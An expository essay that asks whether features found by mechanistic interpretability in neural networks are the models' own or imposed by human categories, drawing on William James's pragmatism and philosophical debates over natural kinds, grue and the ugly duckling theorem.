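# Whether learned model representations are shaped by human category choices

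## What does it mean to ask whether a model's features are its own?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Engineers choose the training procedure and the examples, but they do not specify what the network should detect along the way, and after training they mostly do not know what it detects. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field of AI research, try to find out by studying a network's internal computations. They usually describe a network in terms of its features, which are properties of the input, such as a curved edge or a dog's head, that the network encodes.

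A feature is the model's own if the network's training and computation fix its boundaries, regardless of who is studying it. Consider a report that some part of a network detects dogs. The philosopher William James argued that people divide the world into things to suit their purposes, and people had the category of dogs, for their own reasons, long before anyone trained a network. The network may divide its pictures at the same boundary, or it may divide them somewhere else, in which case the researcher has imposed a familiar category on them.

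### Activation vectors and directions

An image network might label each photograph it receives as dog, wolf or cat. It processes the photograph in stages called layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons, and each neuron produces one number. The list of numbers that one layer produces for one photograph is called an activation vector. If the layer has 500 neurons, each photograph becomes a point in a 500-dimensional space, and photographs that produce similar numbers lie close together.

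Some neurons represent a single property, but others respond to several unrelated ones. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, examined an image classifier, InceptionV1, and found a neuron that responds to dogs' heads from any angle. They also found one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Their tests showed that this neuron detects whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork, rather than some subtle quality that cats and cars share. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Because of them, Olah and colleagues described features as corresponding to directions, meaning linear combinations of the neurons in a layer.

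A direction combines the activations of several neurons, so it can detect dogs even when no single neuron does. Suppose a layer has only two neurons and the dog direction is (0.6, 0.8). A photograph's score is 0.6 times the first neuron's activation plus 0.8 times the second's. A photograph with activations (3, 4) scores 5, while one with activations (4, −3) scores 0, even though it activates the first neuron more.

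Several properties can then share one activation vector by addition. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write the idea for text as

f(x) = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … ,

where each *a* is a direction and each *z* is the strength of one property in the input *x*, for instance how far a text discusses cats. For a photograph, the terms might be so much dog, so much snow, so much grass. This is an approximation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, cite a good number of cases that no single direction captures, and they treat the additive picture as something that holds in some settings.

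Photographs of animals have many properties (collars, sofas, leads, pointed ears), quite possibly more than a layer has neurons. A space of 500 dimensions can hold only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles, and that number grows exponentially with the dimension. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to encode more features than they have dimensions, with some interference between the features.

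Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five artificial properties into two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

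The pentagon's geometry explains why rarity matters. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a property present at strength 1 also registers as about 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on the other two directions. The network's output stage turns negative numbers into zero, and it can subtract a small constant to suppress the 0.31. This works as long as the properties seldom occur together. If two properties with directions 144 degrees apart are both present, each registers as about 0.19 instead of 1.

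Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still described superposition in large language models as "a hypothesis, not an established fact". Polysemantic neurons do not prove the hypothesis, since they can arise even in a network with enough neurons for every feature.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, a researcher needs a way to find out which ones. She can train a probe, a small classifier that reads one property of her choosing from activation vectors. For example, she labels a few thousand photographs as wolf or not wolf, collects the network's activation vectors for them, and fits a direction that separates the two groups. High accuracy shows that the information can be read from the activations. As Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress in *Position*, it does not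 show that the network uses that information, because the activations may encode something else that correlates with the property. If most of the wolf photographs show snow, the probe may be detecting snow.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that the researcher trains, without labeled photographs, to reconstruct the first network's activation vectors. It rebuilds each vector from a few active entries in a long learned list of directions, called the dictionary. Each entry, together with its activation, is a latent. One latent might be active on wolves and another on snow. The researcher usually finds this out by looking at the photographs on which a latent is most active, and then names it. Other dictionaries are possible, so *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats sparse autoencoder features as underdetermined.

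### Three definitions of a feature

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers sometimes use "feature" to mean an internal component, such as a direction, and sometimes to mean a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the component a vehicle and the property its content. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of "feature" in the property sense and were not fully happy with any of them.

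The most permissive definition counts any function of the input as a feature. *Dog* is a feature, but so are *dog-or-lorry* and *dog-photographed-before-noon*. Elhage and colleagues objected that *cat* and *car* seem to be features in a way that *cat + car* does not, and that the same features keep forming in different models. The definition does not depend on human understanding, but it cannot help identify a model's own features, because every possible way of grouping the photographs counts as one.

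Another option is to define a feature as the presence in the input of a concept that people understand. All the examples that prompted the discussion fit this definition, but it makes whether a network has a feature depend on what people understand. Suppose the animal network separates wolves from dogs by a statistical regularity of texture that nobody has a word for. By this definition the network has no feature there, but it would gain one once somebody worked out what the regularity was, even if none of its weights changed. Elhage and colleagues raised a similar difficulty with AlphaFold, the program that predicts protein structures, which might discover an important chemical structure that people do not at first understand.

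Elhage and colleagues favoured a definition that counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron to it. Their example is curve detectors, which appear repeatedly in capable vision networks. People don't have to understand the property, so the nameless texture qualifies if large networks reliably give it a neuron. They admitted that the definition is slightly circular. For properties that so far appear only in polysemantic neurons, it also relies on the hope that networks larger than any yet examined would dedicate neurons to them. Human choices can still influence which properties qualify. If every large classifier learns from photographs that people took and sorted into dogs and wolves, every one of them may well dedicate a neuron to wolves because of how people sorted the photographs.

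Later definitions differ on whether a feature must be interpretable to humans. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as units that do not break down into simpler independent factors, and they argue against building human concepts into the definition. They cite adversarial examples, in which changes to a picture too slight for people to notice fool the network. Some researchers read these as evidence of patterns that models use but that mean nothing to humans. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) includes interpretability in its definition, describing features as directions "corresponding to interpretable concepts". Barez and colleagues allow that a concept may have no natural human description, then introduce "feature" as a representation of a human-interpretable concept, but their formal definition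 mentions only a concept, so whether the nameless texture counts as a feature depends on which statement one uses.

### Where human categories enter

People make choices at three stages before they can say "this network has a wolf feature": training the network, decomposition (splitting its activations into parts), and naming the parts. They can supply the category at one stage and not at another.

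People supply a network's training data, labels and objective, as they did for the animal network, but the network does not necessarily draw its boundary where the labels suggest. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a classifier that was deliberately trained to go wrong. The experimenters picked 20 training pictures so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. The labels were ordinary human categories, but the classifier separated the pictures by their backgrounds.

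A less contrived case involves the Siberian husky and the Alaskan malamute, two sled dogs that look very alike. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) picks out the components that matter most to an image classifier for each breed. Most show parts of the dog's head, but some show grass or the tops of human heads. To test the human heads, which are not part of any breed standard, the experimenters pasted a person into the corner of sixty pictures. The average score for husky fell from 0.377 to 0.265, level with the score for malamute.

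Decomposition tools differ greatly in how much they introduce human categories. With a probe, the researcher chooses the category. Suppose she trains a probe to distinguish tame from wild animals using the activations of the animal network, which never received those labels. She has introduced the category during decomposition; it did not come from the network's training labels. If the probe works, that by itself shows only that the activations contain enough information to make the distinction. With a sparse autoencoder, nobody specifies a category, but people still choose how many entries the dictionary has and which photographs to run through the network. These choices can affect whether dogs get a single latent or one for each breed.

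Researchers name a feature last, and the name can misdescribe it. The researchers who rigged the classifier described its cue as snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, but a husky on a white carpet has only the second. The title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives a more obvious example of a name that does not fit. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) discuss a single unit in a language model whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text reasonably well, and which its discoverers called the "sentiment neuron". They think the label invites confirmation bias, because it suggests that the network's category is the human one when the two probably differ in systematic ways. They would coin a new word instead. Joshi and colleagues add that even a description that correctly predicts when a latent is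 active does not establish what the latent does inside the network.

High-low frequency detectors show how much human influence can differ between these places. Olah and colleagues found these neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1. They respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other. Nobody had trained the network to detect this property, and nobody had probed for it, because nobody expected it. Researchers found the neurons first and named them afterwards. But human choices may still have influenced training. Olah and colleagues think the detectors help find the edges of objects, especially against out-of-focus backgrounds, and blurred backgrounds are partly a result of how people take photographs.

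So a model's own feature can have human origins. If training on human labels gives the animal network a direction that separates wolves from dogs, and its later layers use that direction, then wolf is both a human category and the model's own feature. The tame-or-wild probe may not have found a feature that the network uses. Evidence about where a category came from doesn't settle whether the network computes with it, or vice versa.

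### What a search can miss

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of searching a network. Concept-based interpretability starts with a list of concepts the network might use and looks for components that match. Reverse engineering starts by splitting the network into components, then tries to work out what each one does. An auditor taking the concept-based route with an animal network trained on the rigged wolf pictures might build probes for ears, muzzles, fur and tails. The probes may all succeed, and she may report that the network encodes sensible anatomy, even though it still calls a husky in the snow a wolf.

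People do miss such things. The 2016 experimenters showed their subjects ten of the rigged classifier's predictions, including a husky on snow that it had labeled a wolf and a wolf without snow that it had labeled a husky. More than a third of the subjects said they trusted the classifier. A little under half mentioned snow as a pattern it might be using, and all of them also proposed other patterns. Their trust dropped substantially after they saw explanations of individual predictions. The experimenters note that the sample was small, but about half the subjects did not mention snow, even though it is easy to see and name.

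Other known cases are similar. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognise elephants more by their hide than by their outline, and fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. An auditor could have put hide texture or fingers on her list if she had thought of them. Barez and colleagues note that methods which fix their concepts in advance cannot discover others. They suggest that discovery methods may be more useful for safety work, where the most concerning failures are those nobody has thought of yet.

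Human categories are still useful as a starting point, since someone who needs to know whether a network encodes wolves has to ask about wolves. Olah and colleagues also report, after thousands of hours studying individual neurons, that the typical one is understandable, though sometimes only after a long period of puzzlement. If that holds generally, a search guided by human categories would miss less than the snow example suggests. This evidence is hard to weigh because, as Barez and colleagues observe, most interpretability research concentrates on concepts that people readily understand, and few researchers have looked for others.

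## What did William James claim about concepts and purposes?

*Pragmatism* (1907) contains eight lectures that William James, a philosopher and psychologist, gave in Boston and New York the previous winter. In them he defended pragmatism, which judges an idea by the difference it makes to people's experience. His argument about how people divide up the world is in the seventh lecture, *Pragmatism and Humanism*. James took the term "humanism" from F. C. S. Schiller, a fellow pragmatist, who used it for the view that people's truths are partly man-made, to an extent that nobody can determine.

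James compares truth with law and language. Law grew out of particular judgments and language out of particular ways of speaking, though judges and schoolteachers sometimes talk as if the law or the Latin tongue had existed, complete, before anyone gave a judgment or spoke a sentence. James thinks truths accumulate in the same way, with each new one fitted to those already in place.

### From sensation to description

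James starts from sensations, over whose nature, order and quantity people have almost no control. A sensation simply occurs, and only what someone says about it, such as a name or a theory of its cause, can be true or false. But people notice and stress the sensations that matter to them, so James writes that "the what depends on the which; and the which depends on us." Someone who has stressed different sensations will give a different description, which may be just as accurate.

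James gives the example of the Battle of Waterloo, which is a victory to an Englishman and a defeat to a Frenchman, although the details of the fighting are the same for both. Sensations cannot determine which account to give. James compares them to a client who has given his case to a lawyer and must sit in court while the lawyer presents it in whatever way seems most useful.

So far the argument shows that people's interests influence which truths they state, but not that interests determine what things exist. "The English won" and "the French lost" describe the same relation between the two sides, and a historian with no stake in the battle could state both. James goes further and claims that people break the continuous flow of experience into things "at our will", and so create the subjects of both their true and false statements. He supports this claim with a series of examples.

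### The examples

The simplest example is the number 27. It is the cube of 3, the product of 3 and 9, 26 plus 1, and 100 minus 73, and none of these is truer than the others. Someone who left 28 dollars in a drawer and finds 27 will think of the number as 28 minus 1, while someone fitting a 27-inch shelf into a 26-inch cupboard will think of it as 26 plus 1, because she has to saw off the extra inch. One fact can have many correct descriptions, and which one a person uses can depend on the task. But the choice is limited to correct descriptions, since no task makes 27 the product of 4 and 7.

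People can treat a chessboard as dark squares on a light board or as light squares on a dark board, and James accepts both views. When people pick one, they choose what counts as a thing and what counts as background.

People also choose how to divide a six-pointed star into parts. James describes it as two large triangles crossing each other, as a hexagon with legs at its corners, and as six small triangles joined at their tips. The drawing has two parts if they are large triangles and six if they are small ones, and nothing in it favours either count. Drawn in outline, the star consists of eighteen short line segments, and either set of triangles accounts for all of them. Someone who wanted a short list of parts would choose the two large triangles, but wanting a short list is also a purpose. Of all James's examples, this one is closest to splitting activation vectors into features, where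 more than one dictionary may rebuild the same vectors.

People make a constellation by picking a few stars out of the many in the night sky and treating them as a group. James uses the example of seven stars that have been called the Great Bear, Charles's Wain (a wagon) and the Dipper. He regards all three names as applicable and none as false. Grouping the stars is a separate act from naming them, since the people in his example agree on which seven belong together and disagree only about what to call them.

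James's last example is his lecture audience. To him, it is one thing that grows restless or attentive. To the people in it, the real things are individual persons. An anatomist would divide each person into organs, a histologist (who studies tissues) would divide the organs into cells, and a chemist would divide the cells into molecules. These divisions are nested, so each inquirer can accept all the others. Her purpose decides how finely she divides. It is less clear whether her purpose also decides where the boundaries are, since a histologist seems to find the edge of a cell rather than draw it. That doubt leads to the dispute over natural kinds, groupings said to reflect how the world is organised.

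James extends the point from things to their properties, using Julius Caesar as an example. Caesar crossed the Rubicon and threatened Rome's freedom. James adds that he is also a pest in American schoolrooms, because schoolboys have to read him. This last description depends entirely on how people reacted to Caesar long after his death, but James considers it as true of him as the others.

James then goes further and says that which description people may treat as "the more true" depends entirely on their use for it. That does not follow from his examples, in which every description is true and one is more useful. His earlier work on psychology made a claim that is easier to defend, that the familiar ways of conceiving things are no truer than the others, only more often useful.

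### Concepts as instruments

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James called a conception "nothing but a teleological instrument", meaning a tool that serves some end. The phrase goes back to an article he published in 1879. He used "conception" to mean the act of singling something out and being able to mean the same thing again later, which does not require language. He remarks that a polyp, a very simple water animal, would be a conceptual thinker if the feeling "Hollo! thingumbob again!" passed through its mind.

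He also compares a set of concepts to a sieve. Most facts fall through because they are too subtle or unimportant for any concept to hold. Whatever stays on the sieve acquires all the properties that go with its concept. Someone who identifies a spot of light as a pebble stops grouping it with the things beside it and starts grouping it with other pebbles, however far away.

In the chapter on reasoning, James explains what the instrument is for. He writes a piece of reasoning as

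S is M; M is P; therefore S is P,

where S is the thing at hand, M is the property by which the reasoner conceives of it, and P is a consequence she cares about. Suppose she needs to light a fire and has only a sheet of writing paper. The sheet (S) is combustible (M), and combustible things will start a fire (P), so the sheet will do. If she wanted to write a letter, she would conceive of the same sheet as a surface for ink. It is also thin, eight inches by ten, American, and a furlong east of a certain stone in a neighbour's field, and the list has no end. James calls M the essence of the thing. An essence, for him, is whichever property matters so much to someone's present interests that she may neglect the rest.

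William James claimed that a thing has an essence only relative to a purpose. An army supply officer conceives of a man as someone who eats so many pounds of food a day, a general as someone who marches so many miles, and a chair-maker as a certain shape. James argued that most people think a sheet of paper really is paper and only happens to be fuel because their usual purpose for it is so constant that they have stopped noticing it. He wrote that everyday names and the properties they suggest "characterize us more than they characterize the thing."

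James applies this view to science too. He says water is no more deeply H-O-H than it is something that quenches thirst, and that chemists put the formula first only because it is more useful for making deductions. This is a difficult case for him. If the formula helps a chemist work out why water dissolves sugar, but knowing that water dissolves sugar does not reveal the formula, then the two descriptions are not quite equal. The chemist's purpose explains why she wants a description that supports deductions, but not why this one supports so many.

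Jackman, in *William James's Naturalistic Account of Concepts and His 'Rejection of Logic'*, takes the *Principles* as the basis of James's later philosophy. On his reading, concepts are simplifications that people developed to cope with their surroundings, so a concept's structure may not match that of the thing it describes. He gives the example of a frog that treats every small flying object as food, and so sometimes swallows a fly-sized pellet shot past it. A more discriminating frog would make fewer mistakes, but it might also be slower and catch fewer flies.

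### What interests cannot change

James gives interests a large role, but he also says that every belief has to take into account three parts of reality: sensations, the relations between sensations, and the truths that people already hold.

Sensations come whether or not anyone wants them, and James never says otherwise. He says that people choose which ones to emphasise.

Some relations between things are accidental, such as when and where they occur, and others are fixed, such as likeness. James holds that people perceive likeness directly when they compare two things, and that it depends on the things themselves. Someone looking at two shades of green and a red can choose whether to sort them by colour, but not which two match most closely in colour. In the *Principles*, James describes someone who chooses to cut a polygon into triangles in her imagination. When she compares the triangles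 with the original shape, she "cannot help finding" that they fill it exactly. *understanding william james' 'humanism and truth'*, a blog commentary on one of his later essays, reports that he makes the same point about the Dipper, where someone has to ask how many stars it contains, but the answer is always seven.

Whether a conception leads to correct conclusions also depends on how the world is. James imagines a world in which properties occurred together at random, so that M came with P one time and with Q the next. Nobody could reason in such a world, whatever essences they picked. In the actual world, some properties regularly occur together, or "hunt in couples", as he puts it. A soaked sheet of paper won't light, even if a person who badly needs a fire conceives of it as fuel.

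James thinks that experience and inborn structure, as well as purpose, shape how people think. In the last chapter of the *Principles*, he says that experience makes the mind a mirror of how things are connected in space and time, so people become sure that fire burns but remain unsure whether a strange dog will bark. He also argues that the capacity to sense red or cold belongs to the mind's inborn structure, though experience has to awaken it. Elsewhere, in a passage that *Introduction to William James* quotes, he insists that the knower is an actor and "not simply a mirror". The two remarks about mirrors are compatible if experience supplies the regularities and interests determine which of them people pick out and use.

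James says previous truths are the least stubborn of the three parts of reality and often give way, but they affect almost everything. Only the most recent fraction of experience reaches people without human influence, and they immediately fit it to what they already believe. James doubts that anyone can take in an impression without some preconception of what impressions there might be. In his account, beliefs determine what people notice, which determines what they do and therefore what they experience next. He credits prehistoric ancestors with discovering the basic concepts of common sense, such as thing, kind and cause.

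### Bradley's charge of caprice

The British philosopher F. H. Bradley thought that humanism allowed people to believe whatever they liked. He wrote that a humanist who understood his own doctrine would have to hold "any idea however mad to be the truth" if someone was resolved to have it so, and to call any end rational, however perverted, if someone personally insisted on it.

James replies briefly in the lecture that reality, as humanists understand it, resists as well as yields, and that people constantly have to take account of it. He then complains that critics had treated his essay *The Will to Believe* similarly, attacking its title and neglecting its contents. After receiving a proof of Bradley's article on truth and practice, he wrote another essay, "Humanism and Truth", which appears in *The Meaning of Truth*. In it, he asks critics to weigh humanism as a whole against its alternatives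 and not to expect a single contradiction to refute it.

These replies mostly restate the position, but James had better material. The three parts of reality rule out a great many mad ideas. A man determined to find 28 dollars in a drawer that holds 27 will still be a dollar short when he tries to pay a bill for 28. In a footnote on classification in the *Principles*, James quotes a former student, R. W. Black, who had mistaken a portrait of Shakespeare for one of Hawthorne. Both pictures showed a bald forehead, a moustache and flowing hair, so Black asked why he had been wrong to group them. Black answered that a classification is fanciful unless it serves some end beyond the momentary satisfaction of believing it, and calling the portrait Hawthorne served no other end.

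James can explain why a mad idea fails, but he gives no comparable account of what is wrong with a perverse purpose. In another footnote he writes that one conception could be truer than another only if one purpose were truer than another, and that this would require some absolute standard for purposes, which he does not offer. In the lecture he asks whether the things people add to reality make it better or worse, but his example is a matter of taste. His friend Frederick Myers was humorously indignant that Americans saw a kitchen utensil in a magnificent group of stars.

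In *Lecture VI* of the same series, James says that people keep a stock of extra truths in their memories and reference books because almost any object may become important some day. A belief can stay there for years, verifiable but of no present use, so his account doesn't seem to make truth depend on whatever people want at the moment.

### Four separate claims

James presents this as one doctrine, but it contains at least four claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

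1. *Several carvings fit the same facts.* The star is the clearest example. For a network, the claim would hold if researchers could divide its activation vectors in two ways that drew different boundaries and accounted for the vectors equally well. It would fail if every adequate division turned out to be the same.

2. *Interest selects among the carvings.* If so, a change of purpose should change the division even when the facts stay the same. Researchers could train two networks on the same animal photographs, one to name the species and the other to say whether the animal is tame, and compare what each learns to detect. If very different tasks kept producing the same features, something other than purpose would be selecting them.

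3. *Inherited categories shape new ones.* James could not bring up a person without inherited concepts to see what she would notice. Researchers can do something similar with networks, by changing or withholding the labels and text that people supply and checking which features change as a result.

4. *No carving is free of the human contribution.* This is the hardest to test, because anyone who reported an exception would have to describe it in human terms. James himself leaves some room here. He allows that other pragmatists may try to reach reality's independent core by peeling off the man-made wrappings. He also says that an account which nobody could ever improve would be absolutely true, although it would still contain human elements. Researchers can test a weaker claim by measuring how much a feature changes when they change the labels, the tool or the person doing the describing.

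Evidence for one of these claims does not automatically support the others. For example, two dictionaries might describe a network equally well even if human categories had no influence on its training, and human labels might shape a network so thoroughly that only one division of its activations fits.

James, following Schiller, thought nobody could measure how much humans contribute to their own truths. He compared the question to asking whether a river makes its banks or the banks make the river. He may be right about people, but researchers can at least retrain a network with one human influence changed and the others held constant, which nobody can do with the history of human thought.

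### Whose purposes?

James says that people carve out everything "just as we carve out constellations". A constellation is a poor model for a concept in one respect, because a thinker forms her own concepts, and they affect what she does. The woman who conceives of her writing paper as fuel burns it, and the frog snaps at a passing pellet whether or not a biologist has described the frog's category. Stars neither form nor use the groupings people give them, and would be where they are now if nobody had ever seen a dipper in the sky.

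The difference hardly matters in James's human examples, because the person who makes a division also uses it. With a trained network, the maker and the user may be different. A researcher who sorts activation vectors into groups may, like the stargazer, have found a pattern that is useful to her but plays no part in what the network does. Or she may be describing a division that the network already uses, such as the one the classifier in the wolf experiment made when it treated animals photographed on snow alike.

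If she is like the stargazer, the purposes behind the category are her own, but if the network makes the division, it is harder to say whose they are. James thought that conceiving had no significance apart from a creature with "partial purposes and private ends", whereas a network has a training objective that other people chose for it.

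## Does the world favour some categories over others?

James compared all grouping to picking out constellations. Philosophers who disagree with him usually argue that some groupings are natural kinds, which reflect the world's structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives zinc as an example. Culinary vegetables are not a natural kind, though cooks have good reasons to group them.

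Conventionalists deny that any grouping is privileged, including those of science. Some only doubt that science can find nature's divisions, as Locke seems to have done, while others think there are no divisions to find. Dogs and wolves are a useful test because almost anyone can tell a poodle from a wolf, but biologists disagree about whether dogs and wolves are separate species.

### Four animals and sixteen properties

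Conventionalists can draw on the ugly duckling theorem, which the physicist Satosi Watanabe derived in 1969. It implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

Take a husky, a wolf, a house cat and a lynx, and suppose that a property is just a set of animals, namely those that have it. Each animal is either in a given set or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 sets, from the empty set to the set of all four. To count the properties that two animals share, put both of them in and let each of the other two be in or out. That leaves 2 × 2 = 4 sets. The husky and the wolf share

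{husky, wolf}, {husky, wolf, cat}, {husky, wolf, lynx}, {husky, wolf, cat, lynx},

and the husky and the lynx share

{husky, lynx}, {husky, lynx, wolf}, {husky, lynx, cat}, {husky, lynx, wolf, cat}.

If every possible grouping of objects counts as a property, each pair among four objects shares four properties. With *n* objects, each pair shares 2ⁿ⁻². Someone who measures similarity by counting all shared properties will therefore conclude that a husky is no more like a wolf than like a lynx.

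It is easy to invent a word for a set of animals that looks random, which complicates the obvious response of counting only sensible properties. {husky, wolf} is the set of canines and {husky, cat} is the set of tame animals. {husky, lynx} looks like a random list, but it is the set of "lusky" animals if "lusky" means "either a tame canine or a wild non-canine".

| | Canine | Tame | Lusky |
|---|---|---|---|
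| Husky | yes | yes | yes |
| Wolf | yes | no | no |
| Cat | no | yes | no |
| Lynx | no | no | yes |

If only *canine* and *tame* count, the husky matches the wolf on one property, the cat on one, and the lynx on none. If only *canine* and *lusky* count, it matches the lynx on one and the cat on none. If all three count, every pair of animals matches on exactly one, which is a small example of Watanabe's result. "Tame" can be called an artificial compound as easily as "lusky" can, because someone who had grown up with "canine" and "lusky" could define a tame animal as a lusky canine or a non-lusky non-canine.

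A person therefore has to treat some properties as more important than others to get any differences in similarity. If she gives *canine* a weight of 3, *tame* a weight of 1 and every other property 0, the husky scores 3 with the wolf and 1 with the cat. If she swaps the weights, the scores swap too. A zoologist might prefer the first weighting, while someone deciding which animals to let into the house might prefer the second. The theorem implies that counting properties cannot produce a weighting, but it leaves open whether some weightings are better than others.

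### Grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that past observations cannot by themselves show which properties support correct predictions. He defined a predicate, "grue", using a time *t*, which can be any date in the future. Things examined before *t* are grue if they are green, and all other things are grue if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. After seeing the same emeralds, one person could conclude that all emeralds are green and expect those first examined after *t* to be green, while another could conclude that all emeralds are grue and expect them to be blue.

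Whether "green" or "grue" has a date in its definition depends on which words a speaker starts with, though many readers object that only "grue" has one. Goodman also defined "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. A speaker who started with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise. The two pairs of words are interchangeable in the same way as "tame" and "lusky".

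Categories can be as odd as properties. Say that a "wynx" is a wolf examined before *t* or a lynx examined later. Every wynx so far has had a long tail, which seems to support the prediction that lynxes examined after *t* will have long tails. A zoologist will answer that she has already seen plenty of lynxes and their tails are short. But she can use those lynxes as evidence only if she assumes that lynxes examined before and after *t* belong together, and the example calls that assumption into question.

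Something like this has happened in chemistry. Before 23 March 1962, xenon had never reacted in chemists' tests, so they classed it as inert. The same tests would also have supported the claim that xenon doesn't react before that date but does from then on. On the evening of 23 March, Neil Bartlett combined xenon with platinum hexafluoride and got a compound. The claim about the date had given the better prediction for his sample, but the date was irrelevant, because platinum hexafluoride is an extremely strong oxidising agent and would have reacted with xenon in any year.

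Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats grue and the ugly duckling as cases of one kind of relativity, which he traces to logic and language. He proves a general theorem that covers both. Goodman's solution to grue also relied on language. He thought people should prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning they have used it far more often to predict new cases from old ones. That would make James right about inherited categories, since a community with a different history of prediction would be entitled to different conclusions. Goodman's solution does not explain why predictions about green things have gone so well.

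### Quine and evolved similarity

In his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds", W. V. Quine looked to biology for the explanation. He thought that kind and similarity were more or less the same notion, and that people generalise from one emerald to the next because two green emeralds are more similar than a green one and a blue one, even if the green one and the blue one are both grue. He saw that nobody could define this similarity by counting shared properties, for much the same reason Watanabe gave.

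Quine argued that creatures must be born with some standard of similarity. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without such a standard it could never form a habit, because every new stimulus would be equally similar to the old one. Animals whose standards led them to bad predictions tended to die before reproducing, so the standards that survive should correspond to at least some real similarities.

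This is a good explanation of why people find "green" natural and "grue" absurd, but it does not justify their preference. If *t* is still in the future, all our ancestors lived before it. Those who expected green things and those who expected grue things would have made the same predictions about everything they met, and would have survived equally well. Quine could accept this, because he was using science to explain why induction tends to work and did not claim to defend it to someone who doubted all of it.

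Evolved standards also fit the needs of the creatures that evolved them. People strongly sense that things of the same colour are alike, but science finds no deep similarity among them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in discussing Quine. Quine thought each science would eventually replace the general notion of similarity with a more specific one, which in zoology might be how recently two animals had a common ancestor. The thylacine, an extinct Australian marsupial, looked very much like a dog, but dogs are more closely related to whales than to thylacines. So people can correct their inborn standard by finding that another one predicts better. If human interests were all that made a grouping good, it would be hard to see what they were correcting.

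### Lewis and natural properties

Lewis (1983) argues in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* that the difference between green and grue does not depend on creatures. He uses "property" for any class of things, however miscellaneous, so he accepts Watanabe's starting point in an extreme form. He remarks that properties in this sense "carve reality at the joints", but also everywhere else. Any two things, whether perfect duplicates or nothing alike, share infinitely many properties and fail to share infinitely many others.

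He therefore adds that a small minority of properties are natural. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and natural properties are the ones that affect what things can cause. Grue would not qualify, and neither would *golden or wooden* or *owned by Fred*. Naturalness comes in degrees. *Metallic* can be fairly natural even if all metals have no single thing in common, provided it is based on a group of closely related, more basic properties.

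If Lewis is right, some of the sixteen sets of animals are more natural than others, and the weighting that similarity requires is a fact about the world. His main argument is that philosophers also need this distinction to explain other things, such as laws of nature, causation and what thoughts are about. But he leaves open what makes a property natural. The things that have the property might literally share a constituent, which philosophers call a universal, or its naturalness might be a basic fact with no further explanation.

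It is unclear how anyone could find out which properties are natural. Every observation before *t* fits *grue* as well as *green*, and naturalness can't itself be observed. Lewis thinks it unlikely that colours correspond to genuine universals, so green would be more natural than grue only by degree. His theory helps even less with *dog*, *wolf* and *dog or wolf*, because all three are far from the most basic properties and it isn't clear how to rank them.

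### Boyd's clusters

Richard Boyd argues that many natural kinds are groups of properties that occur together because causal mechanisms keep them together. He calls them homeostatic property clusters, by analogy with the way a body keeps its temperature steady. On his account, no single property is essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* gives the example of a dog called Lizzy. Someone who knows only that Lizzy is a dog can predict much better than chance that she has four legs, although some dogs have three.

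Several mechanisms make the prediction reliable. Dogs breed with each other, develop in similar ways from similar genes, and live under similar pressures. Unusual traits still arise, but most do not spread. If a species' colour hides it from predators, for example, animals born with a conspicuous coat are likely to leave fewer descendants. James had observed that some properties "hunt in couples", meaning that they tend to occur together, and Boyd offers mechanisms like these as the reason.

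Boyd's account also gives a reason to reject the invented categories. No mechanism gives huskies and lynxes a common set of properties that wolves and cats lack, and no mechanism connects when someone examines an animal with the length of its tail. The account thus ties the choice of category to evidence about what causes what. A sceptic can still describe the mechanisms themselves in grue-like terms, but would have to reinterpret all of that evidence together.

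Boyd's critics have focused on the mechanisms. Carl Craver argues that people have to decide when two mechanisms are of the same kind, and where one ends and another begins, so kinds still depend partly on human convention. Matthew Slater would drop the mechanisms and define a kind by how stable its cluster is, whatever makes it stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some clusters are stable because of the laws of physics. No element falls between chlorine, which has 17 protons, and argon, which has 18. Craver's objection has much less force for atoms than for animals.

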